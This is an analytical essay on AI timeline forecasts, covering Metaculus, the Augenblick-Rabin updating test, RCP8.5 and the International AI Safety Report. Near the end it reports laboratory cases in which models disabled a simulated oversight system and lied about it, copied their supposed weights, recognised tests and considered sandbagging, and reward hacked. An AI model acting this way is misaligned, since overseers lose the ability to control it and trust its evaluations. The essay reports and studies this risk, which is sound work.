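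Mowshowitz had been less surprised than the AI Futures Project, but he is also less sure about 2027. In a later post, he puts the chance of a SAR that year at a little under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He advises making plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

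### Warnings of a takeover within a year

The November forecasts included worst cases. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Lifland wrote that he felt "very worried that humanity might no longer be in control" within 3 to 12 months. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris sees about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year, and thinks that AIs would then probably take over.

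The three forecasters make different claims, and none of them predicts an AI takeover within a year. Shlegeris gives a probability for one event and says roughly how likely the next is if the first happens. If "probably" means somewhere between 60% and 90%, the two imply a 20–30% chance of a takeover that begins with superintelligence built in the coming year. Christiano and Lifland use "potential" and "might" to say how soon the worst case could come, but they don't say how likely it is.

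People in the field also disagreed about what losing control means. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Mowshowitz distinguished several dates that a "timeline" can refer to, including when AI reaches some ability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. Years could pass between the first and the last, so Lifland's window of 3 to 12 months would mean something very different depending on which date it referred to.

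### Naam's case from tasks at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks most of these forecasters are using the wrong measure. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he replaces benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about the work their own researchers give to AI. At OpenAI, AI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent task length is about nine minutes. Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

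Forecasters often estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, from its score on the Epoch index. The horizon had doubled with about every five points on that index. Naam calculates that this method overestimates the horizon on real work 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, and that the original *AI 2027* projection is more than 100 times too high. He blames benchmark design, since a test needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and those are tidier than most research.

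Some of the gap comes from how each side measures task length. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, but Naam notes that a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing his gaps by ten leaves a factor of three or four. Redwood Research's author reported a similar gap in the spring, when AI's horizon on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. But ten is the top of the range, so the remaining gap could be much larger.

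METR's doubling is compatible with a short horizon. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. AI could save researchers a lot of time by doing thousands of 16-minute jobs, even if it failed at most jobs that take a week. Naam's figures are more relevant to the next step, from AI that assists researchers to AI that does the research alone, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

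His strongest evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* had implied, so the gap is widening. But four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed along with the models. If researchers give harder work to better AI, the success rate can stay flat while the AI improves. It is hard to separate slower progress from harder tasks in OpenAI's data, because nobody ran a controlled test that gave the June and October models the same tasks.

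Naam also doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle AI's share. METR ruled out only an acceleration in training compute, one of several inputs. Its case against the other inputs relies partly on evidence that Anthropic removed, and Naam calls the removal irresponsible for a company that says it's about to double its own pace. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a share-offering document that it has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That judgment rests partly on what the company expects from its next models, and outsiders can't test those expectations either.

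Even someone who accepted a fast trend would arrive at a much later date using Naam's measure. A superhuman researcher should presumably be able to finish a 40-hour piece of internal work at least four times out of five. Going from 16 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, Kokotajlo's April estimate for METR's tasks, the horizon would reach 40 hours in early 2029. To get there by the end of 2027, the horizon on real work would have to double about every two months, after a period in which it grew more slowly than on the benchmarks.

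## Metaculus and the test of whether forecasts move too much

Kokotajlo and Lifland revise their forecast dates a few times a year. On Metaculus, thousands of people can revise theirs on any day, and the site records how the combined forecast moves. Researchers can use these records to check whether forecasters change their minds more than the evidence warrants.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

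Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that a forecaster answers a yes-or-no question by entering a probability. For a date or a quantity, she enters a probability curve, which she can build from up to five overlapping humps. She can change or withdraw her forecast until the question closes.

Metaculus's main published figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus illustrates it with a question open for five days. Alex forecasts 80% throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% but withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The combined forecast is 70% on the first day, 60% on the second and third, and 50% on the last two, a fall of 20 points even though nobody has changed their mind.

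Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second forecast alongside its Community Prediction, giving more weight to people with better records. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a forum analysis of data from March 2023, compares the two on AI questions. The Community Prediction had an average Brier penalty of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The weighted forecast scored 0.168. Only about 50 of the AI questions in the analysis had resolved, but Metaculus seems to have retired the version that was more accurate on AI.

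### What the display shows of the tails

In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave a median of 2 May 2027, with 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030 in brackets. The bracketed dates are quartiles, so the crowd put a 50% chance on arrival outside that range, but they are easy to mistake for a margin of error.

The last quarter of the probability runs from May 2030 to beyond 2200, where the scale ends. The page shows 1.5% beyond 2200, which presumably includes "never". Readers who want the chance of arrival after 2050 have to read it off the curve. Long after March 2020 had passed, the crowd still put 0.1% on arrival before that date, so the smallest figures on the page are partly noise.

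For a yes-or-no question, the crowd's forecast on Metaculus, called the Community Prediction, is a single probability. Metaculus designed it to be "fairly insensitive to outliers", which protects it from careless entries but also hides the forecasts of a worried minority.

This matters most for the questions on global catastrophe. According to a commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, these are about whether the world's population will fall by more than 10% in under five years, and from what cause. That is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, though births would offset some of the deaths in a slow catastrophe. Metaculus can group questions about several causes on one page, but it doesn't force the medians in a group to add up to 100%. It also annuls a conditional forecast without scoring it if the condition never comes true, so a forecast of what would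 cause a catastrophe is scored only if one happens.

The site's record is little help in judging such forecasts, because only eight questions in the analysis had scorable forecasts from five years before they resolved.

### Two questions about general AI

The older of Metaculus' two main AI questions opened in January 2020 under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The site later changed "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI". A second, harder question covers the "first general AI system". An article that cites "the Metaculus date for AGI" could be referring to either question, and in July 2026 their medians were about four years apart.

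Under the weaker question in Metaculus (2023), a single "unified" system must do several things that a typical college-educated person finds easy. One is to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. Another is to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. A third requirement involves the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

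The harder question requires an AI system to complete tasks that at least some humans can complete. Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, has a copy of the question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. According to that copy, the tasks include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine.

The table shows readings for the weaker question. The first two are undated but probably predate December 2024, since more people had submitted forecasts by that date.

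| Reading | Forecasters | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | 1,516 | December 2025 | November 2027 | June 2032 |
| Undated | 1,523 | December 2025 | October 2027 | March 2032 |
| December 2024 | 1,581 | September 2025 | October 2026 | May 2029 |
| July 2025 | 1,663 | December 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | – | April 2027 | – |
| July 2026 | about 1,800 | – | August 2028 | – |

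When a Manifold user opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, the median was even earlier, at 18 October 2025.

For the harder question, Metaculus showed a median of July 2032 alongside the second undated reading. In July 2026, its question list showed October 2032. The July 2026 readings came more than three months before METR's report on Anthropic, so they don't show how the crowd reacted to it.

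### Did the crowd lose confidence in AI?

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weaker question's median moved later by 16 months, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for automated coding earlier by more than a year. The passage of time can account for the median's whole move, so the move doesn't show that the crowd had become less impressed by AI.

Drawing straight lines between the July 2025 quartiles gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. Removing that 36% and scaling up the rest moves the median to around June 2029. A more realistic curve, with more of the probability early in each interval, gives a date a few months sooner. The actual median was August 2028, so the crowd had, if anything, come to expect the milestone sooner than its old forecast implied. Similarly, the median for the harder question had moved only about three months later since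 the undated reading, although well over a year had passed.

The question may have stayed open partly because its requirements are hard to demonstrate. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, so mathematical ability can't have been the obstacle to meeting the SAT requirement. But a developer that trains a model on much of the internet would struggle to prove that the data contained fewer than ten SAT papers. Somebody also has to run the tests, and companies have little reason to arrange an old-fashioned Turing test or have a model play *Montezuma's Revenge*. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the video game and the requirement for a unified system.

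The question's wording is therefore a better explanation than weak capabilities for why it stayed open, at least on mathematics. The wording can't fully explain the median's path, because the criteria were already in place when the median moved a year earlier in 2024. Forecasters may also have gradually realised how strictly the criteria would apply, which would be a real update, but about the question rather than about AI. Metaculus could separate the two kinds of update by asking about the same abilities and having a panel of judges resolve the question, as it already does for some of its most important questions.

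The harder question may instead be too easy to satisfy. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling the system that satisfied it AGI, though only seven people had traded. Metaculus users' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. When their median date for weak AGI was October 2027, they expected superintelligence 42 months after weak AGI. That implies April 2031, more than a year before their date for the "first general AI system". Medians don't strictly add, but some users may have been forecasting when AI would pass the tests rather than when it would have the abilities the tests represent.

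### Movement and uncertainty

A good forecaster's expected update is zero, but that rule alone doesn't determine how much her forecasts should move. Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit by showing that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

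The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Intuitively, news that keeps changing your mind should also make you more certain.

Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 20%, then to 35% and 50%.

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
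|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | −0.0400 |
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 | 0.0900 |
| 35% to 50% | 0.0225 | −0.0225 | 0.0450 |
| Total | 0.0550 | −0.0400 | 0.0950 |

She has changed her mind three times and is less certain than when she began, but a perfectly rational person can easily produce a path like this. Someone forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, she moves to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. If it lands tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. The average is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty. But in the half of cases where the first coin lands heads, her movement exceeds her initial uncertainty by 0.125, a larger excess than that of the forecaster in the table.

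A single path is suspicious by itself only if it moves a great deal. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% and continues until the question resolves has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5. The forecaster in the table would reach only 0.305. Augenblick and Rabin therefore pool many paths and, as a rule of thumb, want total movement of at least 3 before relying on the test. That would take about 55 paths like hers. The paths should also concern separate events, because fifty forecasts that all jump when one AI model is released are closer to one path than to fifty.

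The test also fails to catch some errors. A forecaster can pass it despite ignoring half the news or starting from a badly wrong estimate, as long as she responds sensibly to the news she does notice.

The test also doesn't work on dates, because they have no fixed range. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far it can reasonably swing. Augenblick and Rabin show that even large swings in an expected value can be rational if the possible outcomes are far enough apart. The weaker Metaculus median looks jumpy as a date, since it moved a year earlier, then half a year later, then more than a year later. Converted to a rough probability of arrival by the end of 2025, the same readings go from 25% to 32%, back to 25% and finally to 0%. That is 0.072 of movement for a 0.1875 reduction in uncertainty, so the crowd moved less than expected on this measure, though this too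 is only one sequence of forecasts.

### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and to two sources of sports forecasts. The Metaculus ratios in the table come from dividing the averages in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which cover the second half of each question's lifetime.

| Forecasts | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
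|---|---|
| Individual geopolitical forecasters | 1.20 |
| Odds on Betfair, a betting exchange | 1.05 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball algorithm | 0.93 |
| Metaculus, 5,335 questions | 1.25 |
| Metaculus, 199 AI questions | 1.52 |

The individual forecasters moved their forecasts 20% too much. Careless entries are an unlikely explanation, because the errors would have to be about 13 points in forecasts near 50%. Among the more active forecasters, those who moved too much in the first half of a year strongly tended to do so again in the second.

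The Metaculus analysis did not reject rational updating. But it tested each question separately and averaged the results, and the forecasts on a single question can hardly ever fail the test. Pooling the questions would be a much stronger test, and the AI questions have enough total movement for it (about 4.4). The ratio of 1.52 therefore justifies closer study, but it doesn't prove that the crowd overreacts to AI news. The analysis also included questions about quantities, whose medians needn't obey the rule. And a crowd's median can move when people join or leave, as it did with Alex, Bailey and Cedar.

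Metaculus forecasts were less accurate on questions where they moved more (movement had a correlation of 0.26 with the Brier penalty). As several commenters pointed out, surprising news leads to both more revisions and worse scores, so the correlation doesn't mean that updating does harm.

### Small steps and accuracy

Comparing people who answered similar questions avoids much of that problem. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 participants in the IARPA tournaments. On average, the participants made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11 points.

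People who made small, frequent changes were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and those who made large, infrequent ones were about half a standard deviation less accurate. People who made small changes tended to start with better forecasts, which needed less correction. Frequent updaters started no better than others but improved more over time. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

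When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been 20–30% larger, accuracy improved by about 0.3%. On average, people had if anything moved slightly too little, so a forecaster can't become accurate just by making smaller updates.

That result is compatible with the 20% excess movement among forecasters in the same tournaments, because the two calculations measure different things. Enlarging every step changes only the distance between the first and last forecasts, since moves up and down cancel. Augenblick and Rabin's measure counts every move, so forecasters can move back and forth too much and still finish too close to where they began.

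*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) suggests how this could happen. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

Training can change these habits. Scientific American describes an experiment in which forecasters randomly assigned to an hour's training made smaller, more frequent updates and more accurate forecasts. The training also covered base rates and combining sources, so the smaller updates may have come partly from better reasoning. Half of the tournament questions lasted less than three months. On a question that lasts for decades, a long run of tiny updates could also come from reluctance to admit a large mistake.

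### Who should update after 2025

Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, evaluated forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, so they were far more worried than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. About a third also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

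| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
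| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the share of ranges may refer to the older figure.)

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but effects in the wider world less well. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Even from the correct $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many of them expected would have given at most about $19 billion.

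They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because the company dropped the category. The three medians have an average Brier penalty of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, almost entirely because of the weapons forecast. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

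OpenAI released o3 during the survey, raising the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast had been about 30% below the eventual result before the release, and was about 10% above it afterwards. The crowd overreacted slightly to this single strong piece of evidence, but its forecast became more accurate.

Epoch AI thinks forecasters as a group have little reason to change their views after overestimating SWE-bench scores. Their arguments were broadly sound, and the error could have been due to chance. It thinks individuals may have more to learn, since their beliefs differed. On Cybench, for example, some had failed to extend existing trends, and others had expected companies to hide high scores. Forecasters who made either mistake have a specific habit to correct, regardless of their views on AGI.

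The results give people little reason to change their minds about when human-level AI will arrive. Those who expected it after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The revenue result is harder for sceptics to dismiss, because even forecasters this confident about AI progress had expected barely half the actual revenue.

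## Climate assessments and the International AI Safety Report

Metaculus and the forecasting panels publish numbers that can later be scored. Governments rely more on scientific assessments, in which a large group of researchers reviews the published evidence and states how confident they are in their conclusions. The best-known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first in 1990. The International AI Safety Report, which began in 2025, is similar, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin compared the two in the title of its commentary, *Final report of the IPCC of AI*. Climate scientists have argued for years about how to present a worst case, and many people mistook one of their worst cases, a scenario called RCP8.5, for a forecast.

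### Likelihood, confidence and storylines

The IPCC asks its authors to rate how probable an outcome is separately from how good the evidence for that judgment is. Its guidance note (IPCC, 2017), which dates from a July 2010 meeting, has a scale for each. The likelihood scale assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
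| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors have to use these phrases in the same way, however readers interpret them. The confidence scale has five steps, from very low to very high, and no percentages. According to the IPCC, confidence depends on the "type, amount, quality, and consistency of evidence" and on how well the sources agree. A forecaster could give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to human-level AI arriving by 2042, with very high confidence in the first estimate and very low confidence in the second.

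Some outcomes are hard to place on the likelihood scale because scientists don't understand them well enough to estimate a probability. In its 2021 report on physical science, the IPCC discussed several "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, and for some it gave a storyline, a physically consistent account of how the outcome could happen. For example, the IPCC put the likely sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions at 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because ice sheets might break up through processes that researchers can't yet model well. A "likely" range can leave out as much as a third of the probability, so someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station also needs the 2-metre figure.

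The guidance note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that authors write down their own judgments before discussing them, as participants did at the start of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate modellers can't predict what governments will do, so they calculate how much warming would follow from different paths of emissions. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that they use a handful of scenarios to span a wide range of plausible outcomes. Around 2011, modellers completed four, called Representative Concentration Pathways. One of these, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating of the planet it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its creators meant it to represent the high end of what could happen without climate policy, and assumed a population of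 about 12 billion, slow growth in incomes, slow technical progress and a huge expansion of coal.

The other three pathways all limited emissions in some way, so RCP8.5 was the natural choice for researchers who wanted to show what climate policy could prevent. Many called it "business as usual", which implies that the world will end up there if governments do nothing. The modellers had assumed that governments would do nothing, but they had not forecast that this would lead to RCP8.5.

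In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the coal assumption in such scenarios relied on outdated estimates of how much coal the world could realistically extract. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote that reaching RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and that existing policies pointed to warming of about 3°C rather than nearly 5°C. They accepted that researchers might still use the scenario but wanted them to label it an unlikely worst case.

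Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within about 1% of the pathway's, and considered it the best match for emissions up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters objected that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that RCP8.5's fossil-fuel emissions were too high. A match over 15 years is also weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways start close together and diverge later. *AI 2027*'s grades for 2025 are similarly weak evidence about later years.

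Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who designed the newest scenarios, agree with the critics. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), they write that the emission levels of RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

If Ritchie and Dowlatabadi were right about coal, the scenario was implausible from the start, and dropping it also corrects a mistake, though the words "have become" suggest that the world changed. Revisions to AI forecasts also raise the question of whether the world changed or the earlier forecast was mistaken. For example, the AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025 mostly because it had changed its model.

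Researchers in a modelling project that supplies scenarios to the IPCC, rather than the IPCC itself, dropped RCP8.5. The scenario was a projection only in the sense that it showed what would follow from its assumptions. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The best case has changed too. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modelling consortium IAMC, reports preliminary estimates that even the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

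### "As high as plausible"

The new set has seven scenarios. In the highest, called High, governments roll back existing climate policies, and greenhouse gas emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect warming by 2100 to range from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C across the seven. The IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5 had been 4.4°C for the last two decades of the century.

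Van Vuuren and colleagues require the High scenario to be "as high as plausible", meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They call this a subjective judgment and give no probabilities, because calculating them would require choices that researchers don't widely share. But they expect High to be less likely than the middle scenarios. They judge every scenario as if climate change itself did no damage, an assumption that is least realistic in the hottest one.

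Calling scenarios "plausible" without giving probabilities avoids false precision, but it makes disagreements hard to pin down. AEI, a US think tank, quotes the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, who complained that the top scenario in a draft was still close to RCP8.5. AEI also rejects an older scenario with 7.0 watts per square metre of extra heating, because it assumes the population approaches 13 billion and coal use grows fivefold. If the modellers think High has a 2% chance and a critic thinks it has a 0.2% chance, readers can't tell from the word "plausible" whether the two sides disagree about coal or only about whether 0.2% is negligible.

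Scenarios also go out of date while researchers are using them. In the previous round, modellers began producing emission paths in 2015, and other teams finished the climate simulations in 2020, when the first five projected years had passed. Studies of the effects on people and nature came later still. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives spring 2026 as the planned start of the new simulations for the next IPCC report, which is expected in 2028 or 2029.

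### Are climate catastrophes neglected?

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argued that climate researchers had neglected catastrophic outcomes, including the collapse of societies and human extinction, whereas critics of RCP8.5 complained that climate research was too extreme. The paper pointed out that IPCC reports gave too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given its likelihood. It called for more research on how famine, war and disease could worsen one another, and proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

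Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied that catastrophic risks deserve study but that researchers shouldn't overstate them. They argued that climate research already relied too heavily on implausible scenarios such as RCP8.5. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were plausible, safe to study and still neglected.

Both sides can be right, because assuming extreme emissions is different from studying extreme consequences for people. A study can put an implausible amount of carbon dioxide into a model and report a limited effect, such as a lower maize harvest. Another can start from 3°C of warming and examine what would happen if harvests failed in several exporting countries during a war. Climate research could easily have too many studies of the first kind and too few of the second.

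The worst cases remain possible even though RCP8.5 has been dropped. The modellers' consortium warns that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high-end scenario, because scientists are still uncertain how strongly the climate will respond to emissions.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in January 2025. More than 30 people wrote the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts, as did a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 governments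 and international organisations.

That panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided the content. At the IPCC, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. This takes a long time and probably softens some wording, but it makes the summary hard for a government to disown. Governments don't approve the AI report this way, so they can disown it more easily. The second edition doesn't list the United States among the nominating countries, and TIME's headline on the day of publication was "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report".

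The contributors also disagree about AI more than climate scientists disagree about warming. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

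Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the second edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They did this partly to avoid overlap with a new UN scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes that panel's first findings, on topics including human rights, child safety and the economy.

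### How the report handles loss of control

Loss of control is the most extreme outcome the report discusses in detail. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think it could lead to human extinction. The definition excludes people gradually handing their decisions to AI, because the report discusses similar scenarios under risks to human autonomy.

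The report breaks the risk down into three conditions, all of which would have to hold:

- AI systems are capable of undermining human control.
- They have a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, because someone directs them to or because training has given them goals that nobody intended.
- People deploy them where they have the access and permissions to do serious damage.

The report gives the available evidence for each condition. In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. One model copied what it had been told were its weights to another server. But models couldn't reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. As evidence of unintended goals, the report describes an AI agent that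 researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, though they are improving in relevant areas.

One could estimate the overall probability by assigning each condition a probability, given the ones before it, and multiplying them, as Joe Carlsmith did in his report on AI risk. Bengio and colleagues don't attempt this. They write that experts disagree about all three conditions and that there isn't enough evidence to show whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a real danger. The breakdown helps readers see why two experts disagree, but not by how much. One may believe that AI will never become capable enough, while the other expects that it will but trusts companies to notice dangerous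 behaviour in time.

The report's wording on expert opinion about loss of control has become vaguer since the first edition. The 2025 summary described three groups: people who thought it implausible, people who thought it likely, and people who gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity warranted attention. The 2026 edition describes only two, with some experts considering it implausible and others considering it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. The second group could include both someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 80%. The change doesn't appear to reflect any new evidence about what experts think.

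### What changed between October and February

Bengio and his team decided during 2025 that one report a year was too slow, so they published two shorter updates. In the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain that important changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The table compares the October update with the full edition of February 2026.

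| Subject | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks AI can complete | Over two hours, up from 18 minutes | About half an hour, up from under 10 minutes |
| Models that recognise tests | Found in a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories | More common, which makes testing before release less reliable |
| Biological weapons | Developers added safeguards as a precaution | They did so because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices |
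| Jobs | Limited overall effects | No overall effect on employment, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers |

The October figure in the first row is for tasks that AI completes half the time, while the February figure is for tasks it completes 80% of the time, so the fourfold drop in four months doesn't mean that AI got worse. The International AI Safety Report (2026) team's February press release mentioned tasks of "multiple hours" without giving a success rate. All three statements can be true, but ministers who each read a different one would have very different ideas of what AI could do.

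The second row shows the most important change for loss of control. In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues cite tests by outside evaluators and by the companies in which leading models had begun to recognise reliably that they were being tested. OpenAI's o3 speculated in its written reasoning about whether a task was a test and whether it should deliberately do badly. The edition also reports more cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

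These findings increase uncertainty as well as worry. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. The first edition had already warned that assessments often overestimate or underestimate risks "because test conditions differ from the real world". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), an academic response, quotes this warning and criticises the edition for concentrating on technical ways of reducing risk. The 2026 edition partly meets that objection with sections on institutional problems and on making society more resilient.

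The third row mostly explains the same decisions in more detail. The fourth reflects new research, including studies that found falling employment among young workers in the US jobs most exposed to AI.

### Four futures and a few probabilities

Bengio and colleagues describe where AI might be by 2030 using four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical comparison.

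| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long digital jobs | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
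| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The first scenario is the kind that critics said was missing from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel surveys. The report considers all four plausible and finds little agreement about which is most likely. It argues that governments should prepare for several futures because researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain a particular ability, or whether shortages of data and energy will slow its progress.

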